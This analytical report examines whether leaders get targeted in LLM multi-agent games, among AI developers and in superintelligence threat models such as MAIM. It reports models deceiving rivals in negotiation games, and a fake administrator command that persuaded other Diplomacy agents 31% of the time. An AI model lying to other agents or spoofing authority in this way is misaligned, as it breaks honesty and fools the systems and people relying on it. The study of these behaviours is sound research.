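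An earlier game with similar rules offers some direct evidence of players turning on strong players. In the eight-player game described in *Elimination Game Benchmark*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to drop its closest ally as "too strategically strong to face in the final rounds". DeepSeek R1 urged a partner to eliminate another player because that player would appeal more to the jury. Both were following the logic of the truel, in which each player would rather face a weak opponent at the end. The developer, lechmazur, chose these quotes because they were entertaining, so they show that models sometimes reason this way but don't show how often they do.

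The game's leaderboard, which covers models from early 2025 or earlier, shows no sign that this reasoning brought down the best players. Judging by the points awarded, first-place GPT-4.5 Preview outlasted about 62% of its opponents on average, while last-place Gemini 2.0 Flash outlasted about 38%. This ranking has the same weakness as Murphy's because it comes from the games themselves. The benchmark also counts how often each model is eliminated first. That could reveal targeting, but lechmazur notes that a model may be eliminated early either because it looks threatening or because it is bad at making allies.

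### Conquest and negotiation

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a war game adapted from the board game *Risk*. Four players fight over 12 territories, and the first to control the two regions named in their own secret objective wins. Players can negotiate in private, send troops to help an opponent and break any promise they make.

Forty people played 82 games between them, each against three AI opponents. O'Neill and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with AI players only. An average player would win 25% of the time:

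| Player | Games won |
|---|---|
| People | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% |
| Reference agents (a random mix of six models) | 22.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was thus about as good as the human players, and both won far more than their share, so here too the weaker players didn't stop the stronger ones from winning.

An agent's chances of winning depend heavily on what it can persuade the others to do. O'Neill and colleagues barred one agent from negotiating while its three opponents could still talk to each other. Over a larger set of 162 starting positions, that agent's win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3%. Telling an agent to deal with only one partner lowered the rate to 16.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. Telling an agent to deceive others when necessary raised it to 32.7%, and telling it to drive harder bargains raised it to 30.9%.

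O'Neill and colleagues recorded who attacked whom, but they don't report whether players who were ahead were attacked more often. The rules would make it hard to target those players deliberately. Each player sees only its own territories and those next to them, and doesn't know what the others need to win, so a player could be one move from victory without most of its rivals realising it.

In *Diplomacy*, by contrast, everyone can see who is ahead. Seven powers compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe before the First World War, and a power wins by holding 18 of them. Players negotiate and then move at the same time, with no dice. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) had each model they tested play France 20 times against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small.

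After each round of talks, the players rated their relations on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. For nearly all the models tested, relations with the other players worsened steeply as the model gained supply centres. This is the clearest sign in any of these games that rivals turn against a leader. However, a player usually grows by taking centres from its neighbours, which would worsen relations with them even if its overall strength played no part.

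Better models tended to score higher despite worse relations. The correlation between a model's score and its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, was 0.65, so the rating accounts for about 42% of the variation in scores. Agent Island lacks this kind of independent comparison. But all six opponents were the same weak model every time, so the result doesn't show how a leader would do against rivals close to its own level.

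OpenAI's o3, one of the best players, stayed on good terms with its rivals even when it had a large army. Duffy and colleagues suspected that it was held back by its reluctance to take land from allies, so they ran the games again without negotiation. o3 had been about level with the other top scorer, Kimi-K2, when players could negotiate, but it was clearly ahead when they couldn't. Xataka On, a technology site, similarly describes Claude as sticking to its principles in *Diplomacy* even when this kept it from winning.

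In *Diplomacy*, o3 did better against Kimi-K2 when no player could talk. In O'Neill and colleagues' game, an agent that couldn't talk did worse, because the other three players could still make deals. The two results are compatible because being left out of other players' agreements is worse than there being no agreements at all.

Duffy and colleagues also tested whether a player can persuade the other powers to improve relations when they all regard it as an enemy. They put Turkey in this position and told the model playing it to use a particular method of persuasion. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy hardly ever worked. Lies worked 11% of the time, and a fake command from an administrator, telling the recipient to obey Turkey, worked 31% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the best persuaders, while the weaker GPT-4.1-mini almost never succeeded without the fake command.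 Mistral-Small, another small model, played all the other powers, and stronger models might be harder to fool.

### What players know about each other

Reputation can matter only if players know whom they are facing. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) varied what agents knew about one another in groups of nine to 25. In one game the agents had to agree on a leader, and in another they had to vote members out until only a few were left. The group succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained by favouring its own model family or lost by being voted out.

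The groups split into factions when the agents could see which model family each belonged to, in all 24 versions of the experiment that showed labels and in none of the 12 that didn't. When Del Giudice and colleagues gave agents false labels, the factions followed those labels instead of the real models. Groups also split when colours such as teal and coral replaced the family names. In the voting-out game, the match between factions and model families, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.55 and 0.76 with true labels and at most 0.08 without labels. Labels also made groups slower and cut their success rate from 96% to 81%.

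The agents in these experiments didn't know who was strongest, but they chose sides by group label, although this gained them nothing. If agents in a real conflict did the same, a leader's safety would depend partly on how many of the others shared its label, so a weak agent from an unpopular group could be in more danger than a strong one from a large group.

Murphy found that models favoured others from the same provider even without labels, while Del Giudice and colleagues found no factions when labels were absent. These results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differ in many ways, including the models. The results may differ because Murphy's jurors had heard long speeches, which gave them more to recognise.

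Copies of the same model might be able to act together without communicating if each can predict what the others will do. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told models that they were playing with copies of themselves. In two-player games, the best models nearly always did better than the equilibrium for players who can't coordinate. In games between two teams, with four to six agents in all, most of this advantage disappeared. The study left the two most capable models out of the team games because of the cost, so this result may not apply to them.

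Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate* describes a small demonstration by an AI company in which six models could see each other's names and had to vote one out. In the first round, GPT got three votes, Grok two and Gemini one. Claude Opus 4.6 then switched its vote from Gemini to GPT, on the grounds that joining the largest group was the safest choice. This reasoning can endanger a leader, but also anyone who happens to attract a few early votes. The demonstration was run only once, so we can't tell whether GPT's reputation affected the result.

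### Language models in truels

Agents that know exactly how strong their rivals are don't always aim at the strongest. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, extended the truel to ten players, with marksmanship ranging from 35% to 80%. The players shot in turn, from the least accurate to the most accurate, and could miss on purpose. All ten were copies of the same model. Its score was the percentage of turns on which a player aimed at the best shot among its rivals:

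| Developer | Less capable model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 (three versions): 20–36 | GPT-4 Turbo: 87 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro: 17 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 81 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B: 36 | Llama 3.1 405B: 93 |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B: 13 | Mixtral 8x22B: 36 |

A player choosing at random would pick the best shot one time in nine at the start, and more often as players were eliminated. The weaker models were thus close to random, and in every family the more capable model aimed at the leader much more often. These models are now well out of date, but if the pattern has continued, capable rivals are more dangerous to a leader than weak ones, at least in games where each player's strength is a known number.

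A model can score highly without playing well. With more than three players, many may do better to leave the strongest alone, as the four-player truel showed. Even with three left, aiming at the strongest can be a mistake. Huang and colleagues describe a game in which GPT-3.5 controlled the last three players, who had hit rates of 65%, 70% and 80%. The weakest shot at the strongest, and the middle player then shot at the weakest. The scoring counts the first shot as correct. But if the others play well, the weakest survives 72% of the time by missing on purpose and only 39% by shooting at the strongest.

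More recent models can work this out, at least in discussion. Opper asked several of them to solve a version of the puzzle as the weakest shooter, and one explained that hitting the strongest would only give the next shot to the remaining opponent. But this was one puzzle rather than a game they played, and it is old and famous enough that the answer was probably in their training data.

### Social skill or a lack of targeting?

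The strongest models may have done well because their rivals didn't try to bring them down, or because they were good at talking rivals out of it. Marksmanship in the ordinary truel does nothing to stop others from shooting, but in games with negotiation, players can also defend themselves through persuasion, a skill that may improve along with general capability.

The strongest player could improve its chances by persuading a rival to change targets. In the random-order truel with marksmanship of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, the strongest survives 29% of the time. If it could persuade the weakest to aim at the middle player instead of the strongest, its chance would rise to 43%. The weakest player's chance would fall only from 36% to 35%, so it would have little reason to refuse.

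Some evidence suggests that influence in a group depends on more than individual ability. In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu ran 90,720 games in which four models each described a secret word and then voted on which of them had a different word from the rest. A player's position in the network of votes was the best guide to its influence. Models that were better at spotting the odd one out also tended to win more, but that link was weaker and could be due to chance.

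However, a capable model may win through better moves rather than better talk. Duffy and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues, which found that Cicero, a system Meta built to play *Diplomacy* at human level, won mainly because its strategy was better. If that is also true of today's models, their success is weak evidence that they could calm rivals determined to stop them.

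Researchers could separate the effects of skill and targeting by rerunning Agent Island and showing each player a strength rating for every other player. The ratings would be accurate in some games, randomly shuffled in others, and absent in the rest. If players target whoever they think is strongest, they should vote out the player with the highest rating shown, even when that rating is false. Comparing strong and weak models with the same high rating would show how much ability protects a player that others see as the leader. Repeating the games without private conversations would show how much of that protection comes from persuasion.

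If ratings were shuffled and nobody targeted the top-rated player, that player would be eliminated first in one game out of seven, or 14%. Researchers would need about 320 games for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%, and Murphy has already run three times that many. The game would also need a real reward for winning, since agents with nothing to gain may not attack a leader.

Murphy's published logs record the votes and the reasons players gave. An easier first check would be to count how often GPT-5.5 received votes in the first round and see whether the voters called it weak or dangerous.

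## Whether capability rankings predict which AI developers last

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have had the top model on Epoch AI's capabilities index since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. All three are still in business, but so are Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and others that have never been first. So few developers have failed that nobody can yet tell from the record whether a high ranking helps them survive. The record does show how long developers stay first, what they gain from it, and whether it makes them a target.

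### How often first place changes hands

On the scores that Epoch AI publishes, the top model changed 17 times between 14 March 2023 and 2 August 2026, and the top company changed nine times:

| Company | Spells in first place | Days in first place | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 1,020 | 82% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 178 | 14% |
| Google | 2 | 39 | 3% |

The median lead lasted about seven weeks for a model and 12 weeks for a company. The company figure was longer because OpenAI often overtook its own models. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes the short leads since GPT-4 as a sign of fiercer competition, but adds that GPT-4 was an outlier when it appeared.

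Rankings based on people's votes change even faster. Smith reports an analysis by LMArena, the site behind the Chatbot Arena ratings. The average top model there stayed first for about 35 days, and most dropped out of the top five within five months. OpenAI's o1 had fallen to 56th place and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to 139th. But companies replace their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still among the leading developers.

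On Epoch AI's scores, the company in first place on a given day was also first a year later 62% of the time. A forecaster who guessed OpenAI every day would have been right 77% of the time. In every case where Anthropic or Google was ahead and a year has since passed, a different company was ahead at the end of that year. We know only in hindsight that OpenAI was the right company to guess, and nine changes of leader are too few for a reliable rate. Still, a company's record over several years seems to be a better guide than its rank on one day.

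The margins at the top are also small. Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with a score 0.8 points above that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so this lead equals about three weeks of progress. In an earlier calculation of the same index, Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds models and tests, and it counts any increase as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. For 2026, it estimates a much larger average gap of 8 points between the best closed models and the best freely downloadable ones.

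Another index shows how much the choice of tests matters. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, while the best models from OpenAI and xAI each scored 61. The firm later replaced some of its tests with harder ones, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On the revised index, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53. Astra did better at using a computer's command line and automating office tasks, while Fable 5.1 did better at scientific programming. By mid-November, a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was in second place on the index.

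The gap can be far wider on a single test. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, while the next-best model scored 7.8%. The same two models tied on an index of coding ability.

### What first place has been worth

A company can grow quickly without having the top-ranked model. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion to about $9 billion during 2025, although it never led Epoch AI's index that year. Much of that revenue came from programmers, who cared more about how well its models wrote code than about the models' average score. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low overall despite being very capable in its own field.

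Price matters to customers too. When Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied on Artificial Analysis's index, the average task cost $7.63 with Fable 5.1 and $3.26 with Astra. A customer for whom either model was good enough could save 57% by choosing Astra.

OpenAI's revenue has grown roughly in proportion to its computing power. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported in January 2026 that annualised revenue had risen from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Over the same period, the company's computing power rose from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts. These figures don't show which caused which. More computing power lets a company serve more customers and train better models, but customers and investors also pay for the computing power.

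Google is the clearest case of a company whose survival doesn't depend on its ranking. It led Epoch AI's index for only 39 days, but its parent company, Alphabet, made more than $100 billion in profit in 2025, so it could afford to stay in third place for years. OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than they earned that year, so they depended on investors' confidence. Falling behind could be more dangerous for them because it might make their next round of funding harder to raise.

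Funding alone isn't enough for a developer to last either. The start-up Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and in early March 2024 it announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff. Inflection had money and a good model, but too few customers to justify the cost of keeping up with competitors.

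Revenue, computing power and cash probably predict survival better than rank does, since a developer closes when it can no longer pay its staff and suppliers. They also tend to change more slowly than rank. Segal gives the United States about 75% of the world's AI computing power in May 2025 and China 15%, and a country can't close a gap like that by releasing one good model. But too few developers have closed for anyone to test this properly. Capability also affects revenue, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the two as independent evidence.

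### What happened to earlier pioneers

Studies of older industries cover many more failures. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), the marketing researchers Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47% of market pioneers, the first companies to sell a new kind of product, had failed, and that the pioneers' average market share was 10%.

Earlier studies had put pioneers' market share at around 30%, partly because they surveyed only companies that still existed. A surviving company could also call itself the pioneer when the real one had failed and been forgotten. Golder and Tellis avoided both problems by using reports written at the time.

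Companies that led the market early in its growth did much better than pioneers. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, rarely failed, and had an average market share of 28%. OpenAI resembles these early leaders more than it resembles the pioneers. Other companies had sold chatbots for years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but ChatGPT was the first to attract a mass market.

A later study, *Is the First to Market the First to Fail?* (2002) by William Robinson and Sungwook Min, compared 167 pioneers in industrial goods with 267 early followers and found that the pioneers were more likely to survive. Golder and Tellis had found a 47% failure rate for pioneers, but they had mostly studied consumer goods and had no comparable rate for early followers, so their figure could not show that entering second was safer.

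A 2006 study by Min, Manohar Kalwani and Robinson found that the pioneer was often the first to fail in markets for really new products, but was safer than its followers when the product only improved on an existing one. AI models seem closer to really new products, which is a reason for caution about all of today's developers. However, all these studies rank companies by when they entered the market, whereas a capability index ranks them by how good their products are. The studies are therefore better evidence that early success can disappear than they are about the value of having the best model.

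### Whether the leader draws more fire

In a truel, players mostly aim at the best marksman. To see whether the leading AI developer also draws the most attacks, we need to compare it with other large companies. This is difficult because OpenAI has been the leader for most of the period and has also had the best-known product, so an attack on it could be a response to its rank, its fame or its money. The most useful cases are large companies that were not the most capable, and companies that were the most capable but not the largest.

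Rivals can copy a better model by training their own on its answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of this in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI led Epoch AI's index at the time, so the leader was not the only target. But the companies did want the newest models. Anthropic said that one of them redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

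Competitors have little reason to copy a weak model, so a high rank attracts copying, even if it isn't first place. Copying reduces a company's lead, but the company keeps its model and its ability, whereas a hit in a truel removes the player.

**Theft and intrusion.** A hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in early 2023, around the time OpenAI took the lead. Between 2022 and 2023, a Google engineer copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres, although Google was not first on the index. Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, when it was well behind GPT-4. These cases suggest that thieves look for anything valuable they can reach. The evidence is weak because companies often keep intrusions secret and may never discover some of them.

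Copyright owners have sued companies throughout the industry. In July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued OpenAI and Meta on the same day. Music publishers sued Anthropic that October, before it had ever led the index, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December. All of these defendants had used copyrighted material, and most could afford to pay damages.

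Lawsuits between competitors come closer to the truel. Elon Musk, who founded the rival developer xAI in 2023, sued OpenAI, the leader, the following year. But Musk had also helped to found OpenAI and had fallen out with its management, so he might have sued it even if it had not been in the lead.

**Government action.** The strongest case of a leader being targeted came in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and took first place on Epoch AI's index. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a more powerful model. According to Fortune (2026), the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying, although the order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos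 5 after US order* explains.

Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic says the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's older, weaker models stayed available, so the government was responding to capability. But it was not responding to rank alone, because GPT-5.5 Pro was less than a point behind and remained on sale.

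Anthropic was also in conflict with the government before taking the lead on the index. Segal describes a dispute in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, after which the Pentagon named the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI ranked first for most of that time, so Anthropic's rank does not easily explain the dispute. Bad relations with the government may have made the June order more likely.

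The order did little lasting damage to Anthropic's position. Willison (2026) quotes the company's 30 June announcement that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers got Fable 5 back the next day, about three weeks after losing it. Two months later, Anthropic had three of the top four scores on Artificial Analysis's index, including the highest. A longer ban could have done much more damage, particularly if customers had moved to competitors and stayed.

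**Partnerships among competitors.** Amazon and Google invested billions of dollars in Anthropic starting in 2023, when OpenAI was ahead and Microsoft was its main backer. This looks like balancing against the strongest side, but the investors also had a commercial motive, because both sell computing power and Anthropic was a valuable customer.

They later sold computing power to OpenAI as well. Amazon signed a $38 billion contract with OpenAI in November 2025, and Microsoft agreed the same month to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Companies trying to bring down the leader would be unlikely to supply it. They seem to have wanted a share of the profits whichever developer won, which is closer to bandwagoning with several sides.

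Prominent, capable companies clearly attract trouble, but these cases don't show that the leading company attracts much more of it than the second or third. A better test would list every lawsuit, government order and known intrusion, then compare companies of similar size on the dates when they were and weren't first. If rank itself mattered, these actions should shift to a new company soon after it takes the lead. The June order fits that pattern, but it is only one case.

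### Why a market differs from a truel

The biggest difference between the AI industry and a truel is that many companies can survive in the same market. A developer may even sell to its rivals or buy from them. The second- and third-ranked companies can gain more by improving their own products than by attacking the leader's.

A leading AI developer gives its customers a better product, whereas no bystander in a truel benefits from the best player's marksmanship. Customers will often pay for that product or object if someone takes it away. The developer has millions of users with a reason to want it to continue, and their support partly offsets the attention it attracts from rivals and governments.

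The contest would become more like a truel if developers or governments came to think that only one could survive, or that the winner would control the others. Second place would then be worth much less, and a developer could gain more by weakening the leader than by improving its own models.

### A worked forecast

Suppose we want the probability that the developer ranked first today will be the most powerful one in five years. The answer depends on what sort of contest this turns out to be. The weights below are illustrative, and so are the chances for a decisive lead and for open competition:

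| Kind of contest | Weight | Chance that today's leader ends on top | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer gains a decisive lead | 20% | 95% | 19.0 points |
| Developers try to eliminate one another | 30% | 29% | 8.7 points |
| Open competition | 50% | 40% | 20.0 points |
| Total | 100% | | 47.7% |

The forecast is about 48%. The 29% is the best shot's chance of winning a truel (a three-way duel) in which the shooters fire in random order and hit with probabilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. The 40% for open competition is lower than the 62% from Epoch AI's index because it covers five years rather than one.

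Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most. When the weight on a decisive lead changes, the other two weights stay in the same proportion to each other:

| Input | Range | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on a decisive lead | 5% to 50% | 39% to 65% |
| Leader's chance in open competition | 25% to 60% | 40% to 58% |
| Leader's chance in an elimination contest | 17% to 44% | 44% to 52% |
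| Leader's chance if someone gains a decisive lead | 60% to 100% | 41% to 49% |

The forecast depends most on the probability assigned to a developer gaining a decisive lead. Raising that probability by 10 percentage points raises the forecast by about six points. Forecasters should therefore spend more time on how large a lead has to be to be decisive, and how likely anyone is to get one, than on small differences between today's models.

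The range for an elimination contest starts at the best shot's chance of winning when all three players are almost equally good. It ends at the best shot's chance when the players in the 1, 0.8 and 0.5 example pick their targets at random. Deliberate rather than random targeting lowers the overall forecast by only about four points, because an elimination contest has a weight of 30%. With a weight of 80%, deliberate targeting would lower it by about 12 points.

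The 95% figure needs the most care. It is reasonable for a developer that already has a decisive lead, but another company may overtake today's leader before any lead becomes decisive. If today's leader has a 60% chance of still being ahead at that point, the forecast falls to about 41%. The calculation should name the company at the start, so that "the leader" doesn't come to mean whoever is ahead later.

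### Asking separate questions

Much of the confusion about whether the strongest will win comes from putting three different questions into one. Each needs its own forecast.

Current capability rankings are useful evidence for the question "Which company will have the most capable model on 31 December 2027?" This question is the easiest to settle, but only if it specifies the index and its version. It should use the scores published on that day, since later recalculations can change the order. It also needs rules for ties and for whether unreleased models count.

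A forecast of whether an AI company will still be operating needs a definition of survival. Inflection AI continued to exist after losing most of its staff, but it stopped competing to build the most capable models. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so xAI is no longer an independent company, though its Grok models still exist. One workable definition is that the company, or a successor that keeps most of its staff, has released a new model of its own in the past 12 months. In forecasting survival by this definition, cash, revenue and access to computing power deserve more weight than capability rank.

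"Which developer will be the most powerful?" is the hardest question to settle because there is no agreed measure of power. Forecasters could measure it by a developer's share of the world's AI computing power or by its revenue, but either measure could understate the power of a company with a secret model or close ties to a government. Asking about several measures separately is better than combining them with arbitrary weights.

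Existing forecasts about domination address a different question. Forecasters on the website Metaculus at one time gave a 45% chance that a single AI system would account for more than half of world economic output within five years of the first transformative AI. Transformative AI here means AI that raises economic growth to 20–30% a year. The forecast assumes that such AI arrives, and it doesn't cover which company would own the dominant system.

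Using that 45% as the weight on a decisive lead would raise the worked forecast from 48% to 62%. But a system could produce half the world's output while its rivals stayed in business, or thousands of companies could run copies of it without its developer controlling them. A developer could also gain a decisive military or political advantage while its AI produced much less than half of that output.

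## What changes in AI threat models

Many AI threat models (accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe) assume that the first party to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, overpowers the rest. If the others can act before it does, the danger may instead come from a weaker state or an alliance of weaker AI systems. This also raises the question of whether people's weakness would protect them, as it can protect the worst shot in a truel (a three-person duel).

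### States against the leading project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to treat a leader in AI much as the weaker players in a truel treat the best shooter. They argue that if one state tries to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals will sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

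*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that rivals would act to stop any one state from being the only one with superintelligence. Such a state could invent weapons faster than anyone else and might even overcome its rivals' nuclear forces, and its promises to use this power peacefully would not reassure them. Rivals would be able to act because training the best models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too big and too hot to put underground easily. They could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on the data centres, which would give the leading state several chances to back down.

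Under MAIM, a state threatens to strike before its rival finishes building an AI system, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. The saboteur therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and it may not need to reveal who it is.

Oscar Delaney's review of the debate for IAPS takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and puts a probability on each step of the prediction:

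| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that MAIM restrains the United States. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China's attacks do serious damage and the United States doesn't back down, which is the most likely route to a war. The probabilities for each step are one person's guesses. Adding ten percentage points to each would raise the 25% to 39%, and subtracting ten would lower it to 15%.

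### Why the threat might fail

The players in a truel know how well their rivals shoot. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that states would be much less sure of their rivals' AI capabilities. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm is harder to see. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although the United States had watched Chinese AI closely for years. A state could similarly miss a rival's breakthrough, or it could attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two sides could go to war, each expecting to win.

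Rivals also need to know when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a leader can advance in steps too small to justify an attack, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully automated AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design their own successors. They expect this stage to last months or years before it produces superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

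The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is the last point at which anyone could react. Outsiders would also struggle to tell when a rival had crossed the line. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would push rivals into accepting inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

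Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without an exact threshold. The United States has said it might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down its power grid. But taking down a power grid is a single, obvious act that somebody has to order. A country that improves its AI a little every month never has to make such a decision, so a vague threat gives it less reason to stop.

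A hit in a truel removes the target, but even successful sabotage probably only slows an AI project down. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. A developer can return to a saved copy of its model, rebuild, or spread its training over several sites. In tabletop exercises where people act out a crisis between the United States and China, the two sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and progress slowed but did not stop.

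Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, raise a related problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its project, and so does a state that ignores the threat and is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. If success is worth 20 times what the project costs, the expected return exceeds the cost unless sabotage works more than 95% of the time, even if a sabotaged project yields nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against sabotage is expensive and slows the leading state. It also reveals that state's intentions, and its rivals could then justify escalating.

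Going further is dangerous for everyone. Wildeford and Delaney point out that, because of American nuclear policy, China would risk nuclear war by launching a cyberattack on an AI project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if AI makes these projects very hard to hack, rivals would have only missiles to threaten with, and would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might attack too early or by mistake, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that the temptation to attack already exists, and that agreed steps and inspections would make it less chaotic. The temptation does seem to exist. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the official, Jacob Stokes, called for the United States to prepare for possible strikes on Chinese data centres.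 The leader would then be attacking the runner-up, as the strongest player does in a truel.

If sabotage only slows its target, MAIM resembles Münster's promotion contests more than a truel, and rivals might erase the leader's advantage without pushing it below them. Missile strikes that destroyed most of the leading country's data centres could still put that country behind its rivals.

### Whom the leader should fear

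A country doesn't need advanced AI to attack a data centre. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Kahn (2026) reports that the attacks disrupted banking and payments. The attacks are good evidence that data centres are exposed, but they provide little evidence about MAIM itself, because these data centres served ordinary customers and Iran was hitting other targets in the Emirates at the same time.

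Forecasters should therefore watch countries that are weak in AI but have strong militaries. The IAPS review suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because China can still hope to catch up. If China expects Russia to take the risk, it may prefer to wait, as buck-passing states do.

How quickly each project could recover also matters. RAND argues that firms or nations that lose the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they cope better with disruption. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) therefore calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. A third-place developer with well-protected, widely spread computing power could outlast a leader that depends on a few huge sites.

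### Coalitions of middle powers

Countries that cannot match the leading countries' spending on AI could also act together. Brookings cites an estimate of nearly $286 billion for American private investment in AI in 2025, and expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. But a coalition doesn't need to match the United States if it controls something the United States needs. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company makes most of those chips.

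One proposal is a treaty that would take effect once its members had at least a fifth of the world's GDP and a fifth of its population. The European Union and India together would roughly qualify. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with countries outside the treaty. If an outsider pursued dangerous AI research, members would add sanctions and eventually cut it off economically. In extreme cases they would claim a right to self-defence. They would take each step together, so that no member could leave the work to others or face retaliation alone. The superpowers might eventually join too, since each could isolate the other by joining first.

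The United States could respond by pressuring coalition members one at a time, much as Qin did with its six rivals. The coalition would also have to act before the United States believed it was close to total victory, because a superpower in that position might tolerate even complete economic isolation for a while.

Other proposals start with the strongest countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and would track AI chips to check that members complied. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares this plan to alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. MIRI argues in another essay that some countries could stay out without ruining the plan, as long as the members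 controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing.

The two best shots in a truel would also gain from a pact, but each would gain even more by breaking it. The United States or China would have the same reason to cheat on a pact if it expected to control a superintelligence, but it would gain nothing by building one first if it expected to lose control.

Forethought, a research organisation, has published nearly the opposite advice for middle powers. It expects American companies to build superintelligence and thinks that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others will by default fall far behind. It suggests that they help the United States and use its need for help against China to bargain for a share of the benefits. The weakness of this strategy, known as bandwagoning, is that the United States will need less help once it has beaten China, so the helpers would have to secure a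 lasting share before then.

Dependence on American technology makes either course harder. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* calls on middle powers to build international safety rules because the superpowers have chosen not to cooperate. It adds that they would have to work closely with the Silicon Valley companies that dominate their technology. Even so, the countries that make chips and chip-making machines could affect the outcome far more than their AI models' ranking suggests.

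### AI systems as allies and enemies

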